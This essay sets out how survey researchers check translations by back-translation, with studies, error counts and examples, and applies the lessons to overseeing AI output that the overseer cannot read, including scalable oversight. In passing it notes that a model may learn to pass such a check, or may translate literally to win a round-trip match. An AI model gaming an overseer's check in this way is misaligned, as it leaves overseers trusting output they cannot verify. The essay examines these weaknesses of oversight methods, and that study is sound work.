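# Lessons from survey translation methods for overseers who cannot read the output

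## What can an overseer do with an output they cannot read?

Back-translation lets people check a translation they cannot read. A second translator, who has not seen the original, translates the text back into the original language, and the person checking compares the result with the original. Survey researchers have used this method on questionnaires since about 1970. People who get translations, computer programs or mathematical proofs from AI systems often cannot read them either, and they can run the same kind of check.

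Eurofound's *Third European Quality of Life Survey* (2012) began as a single master questionnaire and was fielded in 25 languages across the 27 EU countries, plus seven languages in seven countries outside the EU. GfK EU3C's *3rd European Quality of Life Survey Translation Report* explains that the survey asks the same questions everywhere, so each language needs its own version. Suppose a survey manager who reads only English must approve the German version or send it back before interviews can start. If the translation is wrong, people in Germany will answer a different question from everybody else, and perhaps nobody will notice. In the World Values Survey, changes of translation between waves made it impossible to analyse trends for some countries, according to *Translation* (Mohler, Dorer and colleagues, 2016), a chapter of guidelines for cross-cultural surveys.

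Now take someone who asks an AI system to translate a letter into Korean, or to write a program, or to write out a theorem and its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The output arrives and looks fine. But this person does not read Korean, or does not program, or does not know Lean. (Lean will confirm that the proof proves the formal statement. Somebody still has to know whether the formal statement is the theorem they had in mind.)

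Some people who could read the output no longer do. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They argue that the volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI output goes beyond what experts can understand. They quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name "roon", says that people there have little choice but to ask a second copy of the model to read what the first one produced. If the second copy reports back in English, it has done half of a back-translation.

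### The check, step by step

The *overseer* is whoever has to accept or reject the output. The overseer can read the *source text*, which is the original, but not the *target text*, which is the output made from it. The whole procedure, from source text to target text and back, is called a *round-trip check*. It has four steps, which require different people.

One item from the European Quality of Life Survey can go through all four. It names some kinds of organisation: "Social movements (e.g. environmental, human rights), charities (e.g. fundraising, campaigning)". Behr (2017) examined the survey's back-translation records in *Assessing the use of back translation*, and Behr and Hanke (2019) later used this item in *Assessment of Questionnaire Translations* as an example of back translation working as intended.

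The *forward step* turns the source text into the target text, and it needs a translator who understands the source well and writes the target language as a native speaker would. *Back-Translation Guidelines*, from GENACIS, an international study of gender, alcohol and culture, calls for someone who shares the respondents' mother tongue, knows the English-speaking culture, and preferably has a health background and some interviewing skill. In the German version of the item, "campaigning" became *Wahlkampf*, which means "election campaign".

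In the *return step*, a different translator puts the target text back into the source language. This translator needs the reverse of the first translator's language skills, so GENACIS calls for a native speaker of English. The translator must also work blind, without seeing the source text. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg (1998), in *Questionnaires in Translation*, describe a translator who does not even know that a source text exists. A translator who can see the English original may drift towards its wording, and the returned text then reveals little about the German. The translator should also document the translation without improving it, as Behr and Hanke planned to instruct back-translators in an experiment. Here the translator did that, and *Wahlkampf* came back as "election campaigning".

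The *comparison* is the step the overseer can do alone. It needs a reader of the source language who knows what the question is for. The psychologist Richard Brislin, whose work made the method popular, asked his readers to note any difference that might change how people understood the text. A change from "food" in the original to "hunger" in the returned text, for instance, might count, depending on the context. Our survey manager compares "campaigning" with "election campaigning" and sees a problem, because a charity can campaign for clean water without fighting an election.

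The manager is stuck again at the correction stage, because the two lines of English do not show which translator introduced the word "election". The German may be fine, and the mistake may have been made in translating it back. Somebody who reads both languages has to check the German, confirm that *Wahlkampf* is wrong and find something better, such as a phrase built on *Kampagne*, which does not necessarily refer to elections. In GENACIS, a bilingual panel discusses the discrepancies, and the translators repeat the process as often as necessary.

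Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg criticise this last step. They compare back-translation to a "primitive metal detector", which misses a lot, picks up some things and can't identify what it has picked up. The monolingual researcher can't identify it either, and so still needs the bilingual skill they hoped to do without. If bilinguals are available anyway, Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg think it more efficient to have them compare the source and the translation directly. Many survey organisations have since adopted this approach, using teams who read the translation itself.

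Another way to correct a translation is to change the source. Brislin was translating a personality questionnaire that contained the item "I have never intensely disliked anyone". His translators had trouble with "intensely", so he changed the English to "I have never really disliked someone" and used that version. He called this *decentering*, meaning that both versions can be revised until they match. This is hard to do in a survey with a fixed master questionnaire, but someone who gives instructions to an AI system is free to reword the request.

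The steps are the same when AI models do the work. One model writes the program, and a second model, or a fresh session that has not seen the request, describes in English what the program does. The user then compares the description with what they asked for. Correction is again the awkward step, because a user who spots a discrepancy will usually send it back to the model that wrote the program, and no person has looked at the code.

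### Where the procedure came from

The standard reference on back-translation is Brislin's *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), an article drawn from his doctoral thesis and from experiments with bilingual students at the University of Guam. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, notes that Brislin credited earlier users of the method. One was Fink, who was preparing a survey in Laos in the early 1960s and could find nobody to translate from English into Lao, so he had it translated from English to Thai to Lao, then back through Thai to English. Parts of the result differed a lot from the original, so he revised the English and checked the intermediate versions for problems.

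In Brislin's method, one bilingual translates the text and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. Brislin argued that if the back-translation is identical to the original, that suggests the translation is equivalent too. He meant "suggests" as a hedge, and he listed ways in which a poor translation could still come back looking right. His full recommendation had seven stages. The researcher first writes English that is easy to translate and finds translators who know the subject. After the round trip and the comparison, the researcher tries the translation on speakers of the target language, has a bilingual read it critically, and tests bilingual respondents, who answer in one language, the other or both. The last stage is to report how well the different tests worked. Brislin held that the trial was necessary even when the round trip showed no remaining errors.

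By 1986, when Brislin wrote his last textbook chapter on the subject, he had himself dropped most of the other tests and was recommending back-translation together with decentering. Coulthard counts four procedures in Brislin's 1970 article alone, and points out that when a study reports only that it translated "as per Brislin (1970)", readers cannot tell what its translators did.

Back-translation was the part of the method that lasted because it gave people who could not read a translation something to look at, and a list of differences to raise with the translators. Brislin's instructions asked his translators to imagine that he wanted to send a letter to a friend on a Micronesian island. "I don't read or write Kusaien", he told them, but they would surely help him. Most of the people who took up the method were likewise answerable for a text in a language they did not know, and would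 analyse the answers at home in English. Back-translation also gave them a rough idea of how good their translators were, at a time when, by Brislin's account, researchers rarely checked translations by any method.

Coulthard, a medical translator who thinks back-translation should be abandoned, describes its appeal as monolingual control of a multilingual process. He also suspects that it persists out of habit, because peer reviewers who believe in it keep demanding it. Mohler and colleagues now describe it as a method that guidelines used to recommend but that no longer fits the research on translation.

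### Scalable oversight

AI researchers use the term *scalable oversight* for the wider problem of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues trace the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who were concerned with how to train a model well when human attention is scarce. Later definitions focus on ability. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe it as the search for ways that people, or weaker models the developer can trust, can reliably supervise systems whose capabilities may exceed their own. In a proposal called debate, two models argue against each other so that a weaker judge hears about flaws it would have missed. Other proposals, such as iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, break a hard judgement into smaller ones that people can make and then combine the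 answers. It is an open question how well any of these methods work outside limited settings. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) calls it unclear whether such proposals work for research tasks that are hard to supervise, and Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production. A round-trip check is a similar but more modest method. It replaces a judgement the overseer cannot make (is this German right?) with one they can (do these two English sentences mean the same?), and it relies on someone else to translate the German back into English.

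### What the overseer wants to know

Someone who asks whether an output is all right may be asking about its meaning, how it will work in use, or the system that produced it. These questions have different answers more often than one might expect.

*Did the target text keep the meaning of the source text?* For the survey item, the question is whether the German refers to charities that campaign or to election campaigns. For a program, it is whether the code does what the request described.

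*Will the target text work for the people who use it?* A question can keep its meaning and still be stiff, offensive or too hard for the respondents. Mohler and colleagues expect a survey translation to keep the content similar and to preserve the question format, the measurement properties (including the range of answers offered) and the stimulus, which is roughly what the question prompts a respondent to think about. They cite an analysis of surveys from China, Germany, Sweden and the United States that asked people to rate their own health. Translators had rendered the answer "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers enough to make the countries harder to compare. Trying the questionnaire on people can reveal such problems. GENACIS has interviewers ask trial respondents what they thought each question meant, whether they could put it in their own words, and how they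 chose their answer. Programs can have a similar problem, because an English description of the code can be accurate even if the code takes all night to run.

*Is the system that made the target text reliable?* A translator or model that produces one good translation may still do badly on the next thousand pages. This may be the most important question for an overseer of AI, who will not check every page. Brislin thought researchers could learn something about the translators from errors in the returned text, and he recommended keeping or dismissing translators partly on that basis. But he wanted the decision to rest on several kinds of test, which is sensible because each returned text is the joint work of two people. A model may also have learned during training to pass the check.

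The comparison addresses only the question about meaning. A long record of comparisons can provide some evidence about reliability, but only to the extent that each comparison was right about meaning. Even the evidence about meaning is indirect, because the overseer compares two texts in the source language, and respondents will never see the second. Behr and Hanke criticize the method because nobody assesses the translation in its own language. To conclude from two matching English texts that the German is right, the overseer has to assume that the return translator read the German correctly and reported it faithfully, including its faults. If the returned text agrees with the source although the target text is wrong, the overseer has a *false match*, which looks the same to them as a true match. If the returned text differs although the target text is right, the overseer has a *false alarm*.

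In an example from Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg, the English questionnaire item "Please enter your nationality" is translated into another language and back, and the English wording is the same as before. Suppose the other language was Russian. Soviet passports had an entry for nationality that recorded ethnic membership, separately from citizenship, and when new Russian passports left the entry out in 1997, Russian Jews reportedly welcomed the change. The overseer has two identical English sentences but still does not know whether respondents in Moscow will write down their citizenship or their ethnic group.

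## Why can a wrong translation come back looking right?

According to Coulthard, Brislin warned in his 1970 article that a back-translation can match the original even when the translation is wrong, for three reasons. Both translators may habitually treat the same two words as equivalent when their meanings differ. The back-translator may make sense of a bad translation. Or the forward translator may have kept the grammar of the source language, which a bilingual can follow but which makes the text useless for questioning people who speak only the target language.

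Later work supports him on all of these causes of false matches, but his list leaves out two others. Sometimes a source word has two meanings and the translation uses the wrong one. Also, some faults in a translation disappear when it is translated into English, however carefully.

### Back-translators repair what they read

Translators normally try to work out what a writer meant and say it well, but this is the wrong habit in back-translation because it can hide errors. Bundgaard and Brøgger (2018), in *Don't fix bad translations*, describe a case from when one of them worked as a translator. A client sent her a Danish patient questionnaire to translate back into English, with no other information. The original presumably asked whether the information was "credible", but the Danish used a noun instead of the adjective, so it asked "whether the information was credibility". She knew what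 a back-translation was for. A translator who didn't would have written "credible", the two English texts would have matched, and patients would have received the faulty Danish.

Brislin told his translators to get the "ideas and meanings" across and not to worry about every word, and he gave the same instructions, with the languages swapped, to the students who translated back into English. That is good advice for the forward step, but in the return step it lets the translator tidy up a poor translation. Sinaiko and Brislin (1973), in *Evaluating Language Translations*, asked twelve translators to put aircraft maintenance manuals into Vietnamese and back, and warned that a good back-translator can "correct" a poor translation. By 1976, according to Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg, Brislin counted this among the main disadvantages of back-translation.

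Language models can also hide translation errors when they back-translate. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, studied operator manuals for farm machinery. The manufacturer publishes each manual in 16 to 26 languages, and one expert who reads English might want to check them all by back-translation. Oksanen planted single errors in translated passages, changing a tightening torque of 85 Nm to 85 N, "switch off" to "switch on", or "must" to "should". A small language model then translated the passages into English, both before and after training on ten other manuals from the same manufacturer. The trained model hid many errors that the original model had shown, especially the weakened "musts". Its translation quality scores also rose.

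This probably happens because manufacturers reuse their text. In the two manuals that Oksanen tested, 69% and 42% of the text units also appear word for word in the manuals used as training data. A model that has learned to translate a familiar safety instruction with "must" will tend to write "must" again, even when the Finnish has become a recommendation. An experienced human translator of farm manuals might well do the same.

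Clients sometimes ask a translator to change a back-translation so that it uses the same words as the original. Bundgaard and Brøgger read 18 discussions of medical back-translation in two online forums for translators, and two of the translators they quote had received this request. Both refused. One had to explain that changing the English back-translation would not improve the translation.

### Word-for-word translations return word for word

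In German, to enjoy life to the full is to enjoy it *in vollen Zügen*. The phrase means "in full draughts", as in drinking, but *Züge* can also mean "trains", and "to enjoy life in full trains" is an old joke translation. Suppose the overseer reads German but no English.

| Step | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Source text | Das Leben in vollen Zügen genießen |
| Target text | To enjoy life in full trains |
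| Returned text | Das Leben in vollen Zügen genießen |

The back-translator can restore the German idiom just by translating the English word for word. The overseer then sees a perfect match, even though the English makes readers think of a commuter.

In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) found that Babelfish, a free translation website of the time, turned "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese phrase *melharuco para o tat*, then turned that back into "tit for tat". It had translated "tit" as the name of a bird and "for" as "for the", and had left "tat" in English.

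Somers explains this by the way such systems worked. When they could not analyse a sentence, they fell back on translating each word separately, so a difficult text was especially likely to come back with its words intact. In his tests the returned text often scored better than the translation it came from, and the gap was widest where the translation was worst. (The scores came from automatic measures such as BLEU, which reward words shared with a reference text even if the order is somewhat scrambled. One mangled sentence about Russian courts would earn 0.59 out of 1, because about two-thirds of the original words came back. A person comparing the two texts would have rejected it at once.)

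Translation systems today rarely mistranslate "tit for tat", but people still translate word for word, sometimes on purpose. One member of the translators' forums had noticed colleagues doing it when they knew their work would be back-translated, even if the result was clumsy or meaningless. Another admitted that he might choose his wording to make the back-translation easier. A client who judges a translation by how closely the back-translation matches the original gives the translator a reason to do this, and rewarding a model for that match creates the same incentive.

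Dept writes in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that more literal translations generally do well in back-translation but often cause differential item functioning. This means that people who are alike in what a question measures answer it differently, here because they read it in different languages. Dept co-founded cApStAn, a survey translation company that offers alternatives to back-translation, so he has a commercial interest in the matter, though his examples are easy to follow.

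Leaving a word untranslated is the extreme case of word-for-word translation. Sinaiko and Brislin's translators sometimes did this when an English technical term had no Vietnamese equivalent. Such a word always comes back correct in the back-translation, whether or not a mechanic in Vietnam has ever heard it.

Brislin's warning about source grammar explains part of the problem. He also passed on preventive advice from his colleagues Werner and Campbell, who told researchers to write simple sentences, repeat nouns instead of using pronouns, and avoid metaphors and colloquialisms. An overseer writing instructions for an AI system can follow these rules, but someone who needs a letter from their grandmother translated can't change the idioms in it.

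### One word with two meanings

The European Quality of Life Survey included the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used the word *depressiv*, and the back-translator wrote "I've felt low and depressed". Behr and Hanke list this as an error that back-translation missed.

The problem comes from the English word "depressed", which can describe a bad week or an illness. When RWS (2024), a language-services company, asked patients in several countries what "depressed" meant to them, the answers included persistent sadness, loss of motivation and a medical condition. German has separate words for the mood and the illness. *Deprimiert* describes a mood, and GESIS, a German social science institute, pairs it with "depressed" in a question about feeling unhappy or sad. *Depressiv* is closer to the illness, so someone who has been miserable for two weeks may well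 deny feeling *depressiv*.

The back-translator did nothing wrong, since "depressed" is an ordinary translation of *depressiv*. The survey manager then reads "depressed" in the sense they originally intended. Because overseers know what they meant, they tend not to notice that the word could mean something else. A back-translator could help by writing "clinically depressed" or adding a note, but would have to realise, without having seen the original, that "depressed" alone was ambiguous.

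Back-translation can also miss an error when the target language has one word for two things. Brislin tested this deliberately by writing English instructions for assembling a picture from blue and green pieces of paper. He chose those colours because Palauan, one of the Pacific languages his students spoke, uses the same word for both. The instructions were translated into Palauan and back, and a comparison of the English versions found no errors of meaning. From that comparison alone, Brislin could not have known whether the Palauan version distinguished the colours or the back-translator had guessed them.

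So he handed out the coloured paper. Five Palauan speakers followed the Palauan instructions and made an average of 0.2 mistakes out of a possible eight. Five others followed the English instructions and averaged 0.4. The translators must have found some way to distinguish blue from green, but this became clear only when people tried to follow the instructions.

### Both translators make the same substitution

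Brislin's example is "friend" and the Spanish *amigo*, which anyone who has taken a Spanish course has learned to translate as each other. Suppose the people in a survey use *amigo* more loosely than English speakers use "friend", so that it includes colleagues and neighbours. A translator turns "How many friends do you have?" into "¿Cuántos amigos tiene?", and translating that back gives exactly the original English. The Spanish speakers then report more friends than the English speakers, and a researcher could mistake the difference in word meaning for a difference in sociability.

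Dept describes a real survey question about how successful the police are at catching people who commit house burglaries. The literal Slovak translation covered only houses, not flats, but translated back into English it would still have said "house burglaries". Back translation can also miss the problem in the nationality question that Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg discuss, because both translators can treat two words as equivalent even though they group people differently.

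Two human translators may have learned their languages in different places, but Somers used the same website in both directions. An overseer who asks one AI model to translate a text and then translate it back is doing much the same. If the model has learned to treat two words as equivalent, it will probably do so in both directions. Using another company's model for the second step may help less than hoped if both models learned from similar text.

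### Faults that English does not show

English uses "you" to address a child, a judge or a crowd. Many other languages use different forms for these, and a translator can choose the wrong one. An overseer who reads only English may not see the mistake, because even an excellent back-translator may turn the wrong form back into "you". Four invented questionnaire items, translated into Spanish, show this and some related faults.

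| Source text | Target text | Returned text | Fault in the target text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How are you feeling today? | ¿Cómo te sientes hoy? | How are you feeling today? | It addresses an elderly stranger in the familiar form. |
| How is your health? Good / Bad | ¿Cómo es su salud? Bueno / Malo | How is your health? Good / Bad | *Salud* is feminine, so the answers should be *Buena* and *Mala*. |
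| Do you have high blood pressure? | ¿Padece usted hipertensión arterial? | Do you have high blood pressure? | It uses a doctor's term that some patients will not know. |
| My health is fair. | Mi salud es regular. | My health is fair. | *Regular* can sound closer to "average", which may attract more people to the answer. |

Dept warns about formality and about answers that no longer agree with their question. A shift in the strength of an answer option probably damages the data more, as it did with the health rating "fair" in Mohler and colleagues' example.

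Bible translation guidelines on the website Door43 include a partial remedy, which is for the back-translator to add in brackets whatever the language of the back-translation leaves out, as in "you (feminine, plural)" or "we (inclusive)". These notes would reveal the familiar form in the Spanish question, and a careful translator could mark the masculine answers in the same way. It is harder to convey in brackets that a phrase is too difficult for a tired patient, or that an answer option is slightly too cheerful. To find such problems, somebody has to try the questions on the people who will answer them, as Brislin insisted.

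### False alarms

The comparison can also go wrong when the translation is fine. One item in the European Quality of Life Survey asked about taking part in the social activities of "a club, society or an association not related to your work". The back-translation had "an association, a collective or a federation", without any connection to "the professional activity". A survey manager might reasonably worry, because "federation" sounds like an alliance of trade unions and the word "club" is missing.

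But Behr and Hanke list this discrepancy as a false alarm. Languages have different sets of words for the groups people join, and the back-translator, who had not seen the English list, had to pick three from several near-synonyms. Somers points out that even two human translators would not be expected to reproduce the original word for word. Behr found quite a few false alarms in this survey's records, though she thought the problems that stayed hidden were more important.

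Some differences between the original and the back-translation are deliberate. Dept mentions questions where a literal translation would push respondents towards the socially respectable answer. The translator rewords them, and the change shows up in the back-translation. Sinaiko and Brislin's translators had no Vietnamese word for "tachometer", so they wrote the Vietnamese for "rotation measuring device". An overseer who sees that phrase in the back-translation may mark it as an error, although a mechanic probably learns more from it than from the English word.

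Other false alarms come from mistakes in the return step. Babelfish turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian that Somers considers quite acceptable, apart from a possible slip in the gender of "Home Page". It came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". (*Selezioni*, the polite way of telling someone to select, is also the plural noun "selections".)

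A false alarm wastes the time of whoever investigates it, and it can also make the translation worse. If the overseer insists on a closer match, the translator can most easily supply one by translating more literally.

### Which step went wrong?

In another of Somers's examples, translation in each direction introduced a mistake. He used the website Freetranslation to translate a version of the opening line of "Waltzing Matilda" into Russian and back: "Once, a jolly swagman camped beside a billabong". The result was "Once, the cheerful tramp has broken camp about a mouth of the river".

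The Russian phrase *razbit' lager'* means "to pitch camp", but its verb can mean "to break", and the system translated it literally on the way back into English. Because to break camp is to pack up and leave, an overseer would wrongly suspect that the Russian has the story backwards. The actual error is the river mouth, which is in the Russian even though a billabong is a pool that a river has left behind. An overseer reading only the English would have no reason to guess that the Russian is wrong about the river mouth but right about the camp.

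When a back-translation contains an error, it can matter for safety whether the error was already in the translation. One instruction in Sinaiko and Brislin's manuals was for a mechanic to carry out a test "in flight station", and the back-translation had him doing it "while in flight". If the error was in the Vietnamese, mechanics following the manual would run the test in the air, but if it arose only in the back-translation, the Vietnamese instruction was fine.

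In Guam, Brislin found that the number of errors a reader caught by comparing the original English with the back-translation correlated at only 0.58 with the number bilinguals caught by comparing the original with the translation. He concluded that a good back-translation depends only partly on a good translation, and that a poor result can come from the translation, the back-translation or both.

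Brislin also tried to tell whether errors came from the translation or the back-translation. Some readers answered factual questions about an essay from the translation, and others answered the same questions from the back-translation. If only the readers of the back-translation did badly, the errors probably came from translating the text back. Both groups did about equally well, averaging 1.7 mistakes per essay from the translations and 2.0 from the back-translations. Brislin thought his questions might have been too easy to distinguish good translations from bad ones. The method also requires people who can read the target text.

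### Choosing a back-translator

Sinaiko and Brislin warned that an incompetent back-translator can misread a perfect translation. A good one can also hide the errors in a poor translation by correcting them without saying so. Oksanen's model has the same problem, because the training that improved its translations made it less useful as a check. Researchers have not always chosen back-translators carefully. Bundgaard and Brøgger quote the psychologist Ronald Hambleton, who wrote in 2005 that back-translators were often whoever "happened to be available", such as a friend or a colleague's wife.

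The obvious compromise is a skilled translator who translates literally. Many translators in the forums recommended this, and one titled a post "Extremely important: don't fix bad translations". Behr and Hanke's planned instruction to document the text without improving it has the same aim.

But a literal back-translator can also hide a literal forward translator's mistake. Someone who translates "in full trains" into German word by word gets the original *in vollen Zügen* back, and so does someone who recognises the idiom behind the English. The mistake shows only if the back-translator understands the English as a description of crowded trains and translates that meaning without correcting it, as *in überfüllten Zügen* ("in overcrowded trains").

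Official advice on how to back-translate is inconsistent. The World Health Organization tells back-translators to aim for conceptual and cultural equivalence instead of linguistic equivalence, as in the forward translation, which Bundgaard and Brøgger think defeats the purpose. They cite a 2005 review in which Wild and colleagues compared twelve major guidelines and found little agreement on how to back-translate. Harkness and Schoua-Glusberg report that styles in practice range from stilted renderings of every small unit of a word to quick, free paraphrase. The Bible-translation guidelines fall between these extremes. They call for natural word order in the back-translation, but a version on Door43 also has the back-translator keep questions as questions and every comma in its place, so that the checker can see which parts correspond.

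Back-translators have to know what style of translation is wanted. A translator on a forum suspected that a job was a back-translation and asked the agency, which replied that the client said it wasn't and wanted the best translation possible. The translator produced a polished text, and remarked that if the client had hidden the purpose to get an unbiased test, the test had failed. Hiding the purpose of the job encourages back-translators to repair errors, so it seems better to tell them that a source text exists and hide only its wording.

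It is less clear how much else to tell back-translators. In *Translation and back-translation methodology in health research*, Ozolins, Hale and colleagues (2020) studied questionnaires for cancer patients in Australia who did not speak English, and concluded that good translations depend on translators and researchers knowing what each item is for. A forward translator certainly needs to know this. A back-translator who knows it may notice errors more easily, but may also find it easier to guess what the original said.

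Several forum members suggested that back-translators add notes. One found it hard not to turn unreadable Spanish into readable English, so he would leave a note that the Spanish would make little sense to a reader. Another replied that a back-translator has a duty to keep incomprehensible text incomprehensible. The note seems more useful to an overseer, who could easily blame bad English on the back-translation. But a translator who writes one is reviewing the Spanish as well as translating it.

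## How many errors does back-translation miss in practice?

To count the errors that back-translation misses, researchers need people who can read the translation and check it directly, and few have done this. In an experiment with German survey questions, 22 of 29 known faults remained after a back-translation and a round of corrections. Other researchers report better or worse results, partly because they count different things as errors.

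### Brislin's experiments in Guam

Brislin recruited 94 students who spoke English and one of ten other languages, and had them translate or back-translate six essays. The essays covered art, child-rearing, and race and intelligence, with an easier and a harder one on each. He had written a still harder set but dropped it when the students could not start translating it. He then tried out five tests, which he called criteria of equivalence. Coulthard gives the detailed results.

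| Test | What people did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English comparison | Two raters compared each original with its back-translation and listed differences in meaning. | Their error counts correlated at 0.71 to 0.93, but only 51% to 64% of the errors were the same. |
| Bilingual comparison | Bilinguals compared the original with the translation. | They found an average of 1.8 errors per essay in Chamorro and 7.6 in Palauan. |
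| Factual questions | Readers answered questions from the translation or from the back-translation. | They made at most two mistakes on 70% of the translations and 75% of the back-translations. |
| Task | People assembled a paper picture from translated or English instructions. | Nobody made more than one mistake out of a possible eight. |
| Questionnaire | Bilinguals answered in English, in Chamorro or in a mixture. | The four groups' average scores ran from 13.95 to 14.45. |

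The two raters in the English comparison, one of whom was Brislin, largely agreed on how bad an essay was but agreed much less on what was wrong with it. If one listed ten errors, the other typically listed five or six of the same ones. This level of agreement may be good enough for deciding which translators to keep, but someone correcting the text needs to know where the errors are.

Brislin's correlation of 0.58 between errors in the back-translation and errors in the translation means that either count explains only about a third of the variation in the other. Some of the gap comes from the raters, since the judgments of two bilinguals rating the same translations correlated at only 0.75. More worryingly, when people answered factual questions about the texts, the errors that raters found by comparing the English versions correlated at 0.76 with mistakes made using the back-translation,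 but at -0.02 with mistakes made using the translation itself. The comparison therefore predicted how well people could answer from the back-translation, but not from the translation that would actually be used. Brislin suspected that his questions were too easy, which may partly explain this result, since readers did well on most of the translations.

The task and the questionnaire come closest to testing for false matches, because Brislin used only texts that had already passed the English comparison. Three sets of picture instructions, in Chamorro, Palauan and Kusaien, passed on the first attempt. The questionnaire, which measures how flatteringly people describe themselves, took three rounds of translation, repeated changes to the English and more than 200 hours of work. All four texts worked well when people used them, and Brislin concluded that the comparison could predict which translations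 would succeed.

Four texts are a small sample. If one in four matching translations were bad, four in a row would still be good about a third of the time. Brislin had also picked students who had done well on the essays. He never gave anyone a translation that had failed the comparison, because he assumed it would go badly. So nobody knows whether the comparison separated good translations from bad ones or whether the failed ones would have worked too.

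The students were not professional translators, and Coulthard argues that back-translation, as Brislin developed it, detects a poor command of language more than it measures the quality of a translation. The gap between the Chamorro and Palauan results fits his argument. Brislin thought the Chamorro speakers did better because they had grown up near American bases and attended American-style schools from the age of six. He left two sets of Palauan essays out of his main analysis because several were almost incomprehensible. Back-translation will probably show that such a text is bad, but professionals make fewer gross errors, and their subtle errors tend to disappear when the text is translated back into English.

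### What other readers found

When Behr studied the back-translation records of the European Quality of Life Survey, she had additional people repeat the official reviewers' comparison of the English original with the back-translation. They did not consistently find the same flaws as the official reviewers. The hidden problems came to light only when native speakers checked the translation itself. An error can therefore survive a good back-translation because one overseer misses it, even though another might have caught it.

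Schoua-Glusberg and Villar (2013) counted both kinds of mistake in *Backtranslation vs. Committee Approach*. Three translators each translated a 66-item questionnaire about coping with stress into Polish. The researchers sent the version by the translator with the strongest credentials to a back-translator. Separately, the three translators met to review their drafts and agree on a final text.

In the English comparison, 31 items looked fully consistent with the original. The researchers traced the differences in the other 35 with the help of another Polish translator. The problem was in the Polish translation for 12 items and in the back-translation for another 12, while 5 items had no real problem. The remaining 6 were left unresolved because of idioms or an ambiguous original.

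For instance, "Stood my ground and fought for what I wanted" came back as "I stood up for myself and fought for what I wanted done". The Polish translator had made a small change by adding "to achieve" at the end, and the back-translator changed the meaning slightly again by translating this as "done".

The translators' meeting turned up ten more items where the English comparison had found no problem of meaning but the Polish was stilted. If those ten were all among the 31 that had matched, and the 6 unresolved items are set aside, the results look like this:

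| | Returned text matched | Returned text differed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Polish had a fault | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Polish was sound | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| Total | 31 | 29 | 60 |

By this count, back-translation missed 10 of 22 faults (45%) and wrongly flagged 17 of 38 sound items (also 45%). But all ten missed faults were matters of style. If only wrong meanings count as faults, back-translation had no known misses, and it looks fairly sensitive but prone to false alarms.

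It is also unclear whether the ten were really faults. The researchers showed differing versions to twelve Polish speakers, who split evenly over which sounded more natural. The results were preliminary, and Schoua-Glusberg had been arguing for review by bilinguals since the 1990s. Still, the false alarms are hard to dismiss, because most of the differences came from something other than the Polish text.

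In a test in Brazil, Coulthard had two expert translators each translate a physical activity questionnaire into Portuguese and then work towards an agreed version. A back-translation of one early draft revealed no new problems and missed many that the translators had already discussed. This is weaker evidence of missed errors than it sounds, because careful translators also discuss choices between acceptable options.

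Coulthard concludes that expert translators make back-translation unnecessary. In a second trial, however, he did not get an acceptable translation, because one translator was either not an expert or not professional. He takes this as further proof that expertise is essential. The trial also shows a difficulty for people who cannot read Portuguese, because they need some other way to tell whether their translators are expert and professional.

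### Twenty-nine faults in German

*Back translation vs. team translation approach* (Behr, 2022) documents the data from a small experiment that Behr ran with Michael Braun. They started with English questions on inequality and the environment from the International Social Survey Programme and initial German translations. They then improved the translations in two ways. In one, a team who could read both languages reviewed and revised the German. The other was a simple back-translation procedure.

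The initial translations contained 29 issues, including mistranslations and awkward wording. Of these, 22 remained after the back-translation procedure, whereas none remained in the team's final version.

The plan for the experiment suggests that Behr and Braun gave back-translation a fair test. Behr and Hanke had proposed that specialists in cross-national surveys and questionnaire design compare the English versions and suggest corrections, which the German translator would then make. Many real projects have less expert help. Behr and Hanke still expected the team to do better than back-translation, especially on questions where the exact wording matters. With simple questions and experienced survey translators, they expected the two methods to do equally well.

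The figure of 22 out of 29, about 76%, measures how often the whole procedure failed to remove a fault. A fault can survive because the back-translator hides it, the reviewers overlook it, the reviewers notice it but decide it doesn't matter, or the German translator's "correction" doesn't fix it. Only the first two are failures to notice the fault. The figure also excludes any new faults that either method might have added.

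This evidence also comes from a single language pair and a handful of people. Behr and Hanke warned that any such experiment depends on the individuals, since a bad result may reflect one weak translator rather than the method. Tsai, Lechner and colleagues have since reduced this problem in a study of a related question, how a translator's background affects the translation. They had 16 professional translators and 16 social scientists translate an English questionnaire into German. Nobody has yet compared back-translation with team translation on that scale.

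### Four French versions of one questionnaire

The largest experiment comes from medicine. For *Cross-cultural adaption of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015) produced four French versions of the same English questionnaire, varying whether an expert committee reviewed the translation and whether the researchers used back-translation. Comparing the versions can show what each step contributes, which is hard to see in an ordinary project that uses both.

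Fifteen bilinguals compared the four versions with the original and ranked the versions produced with a committee best. A difference this large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand. The errors concerned style, intensity, frequency or time frame, breadth and meaning. Epstein and colleagues concluded that a committee helps keep the content accurate and that back-translation has a moderate impact.

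The researchers also randomly assigned more than 4,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes to receive one of the four versions. Here the translation method made almost no difference. All four versions had good statistical properties, and the questions performed similarly across them.

The comparison with the English original was less reassuring. In all four French versions, each question was related to the underlying trait about as strongly as in English, but the model fitted noticeably worse when the researchers also required each question to have the same starting level in both languages. A French speaker and an English speaker with the same underlying attitude might therefore tick different answers on average. The cause could be the translation or some other difference between the two groups of patients. Comparing the French versions only with each other would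 not have revealed this difference from the English, because all four shared it.

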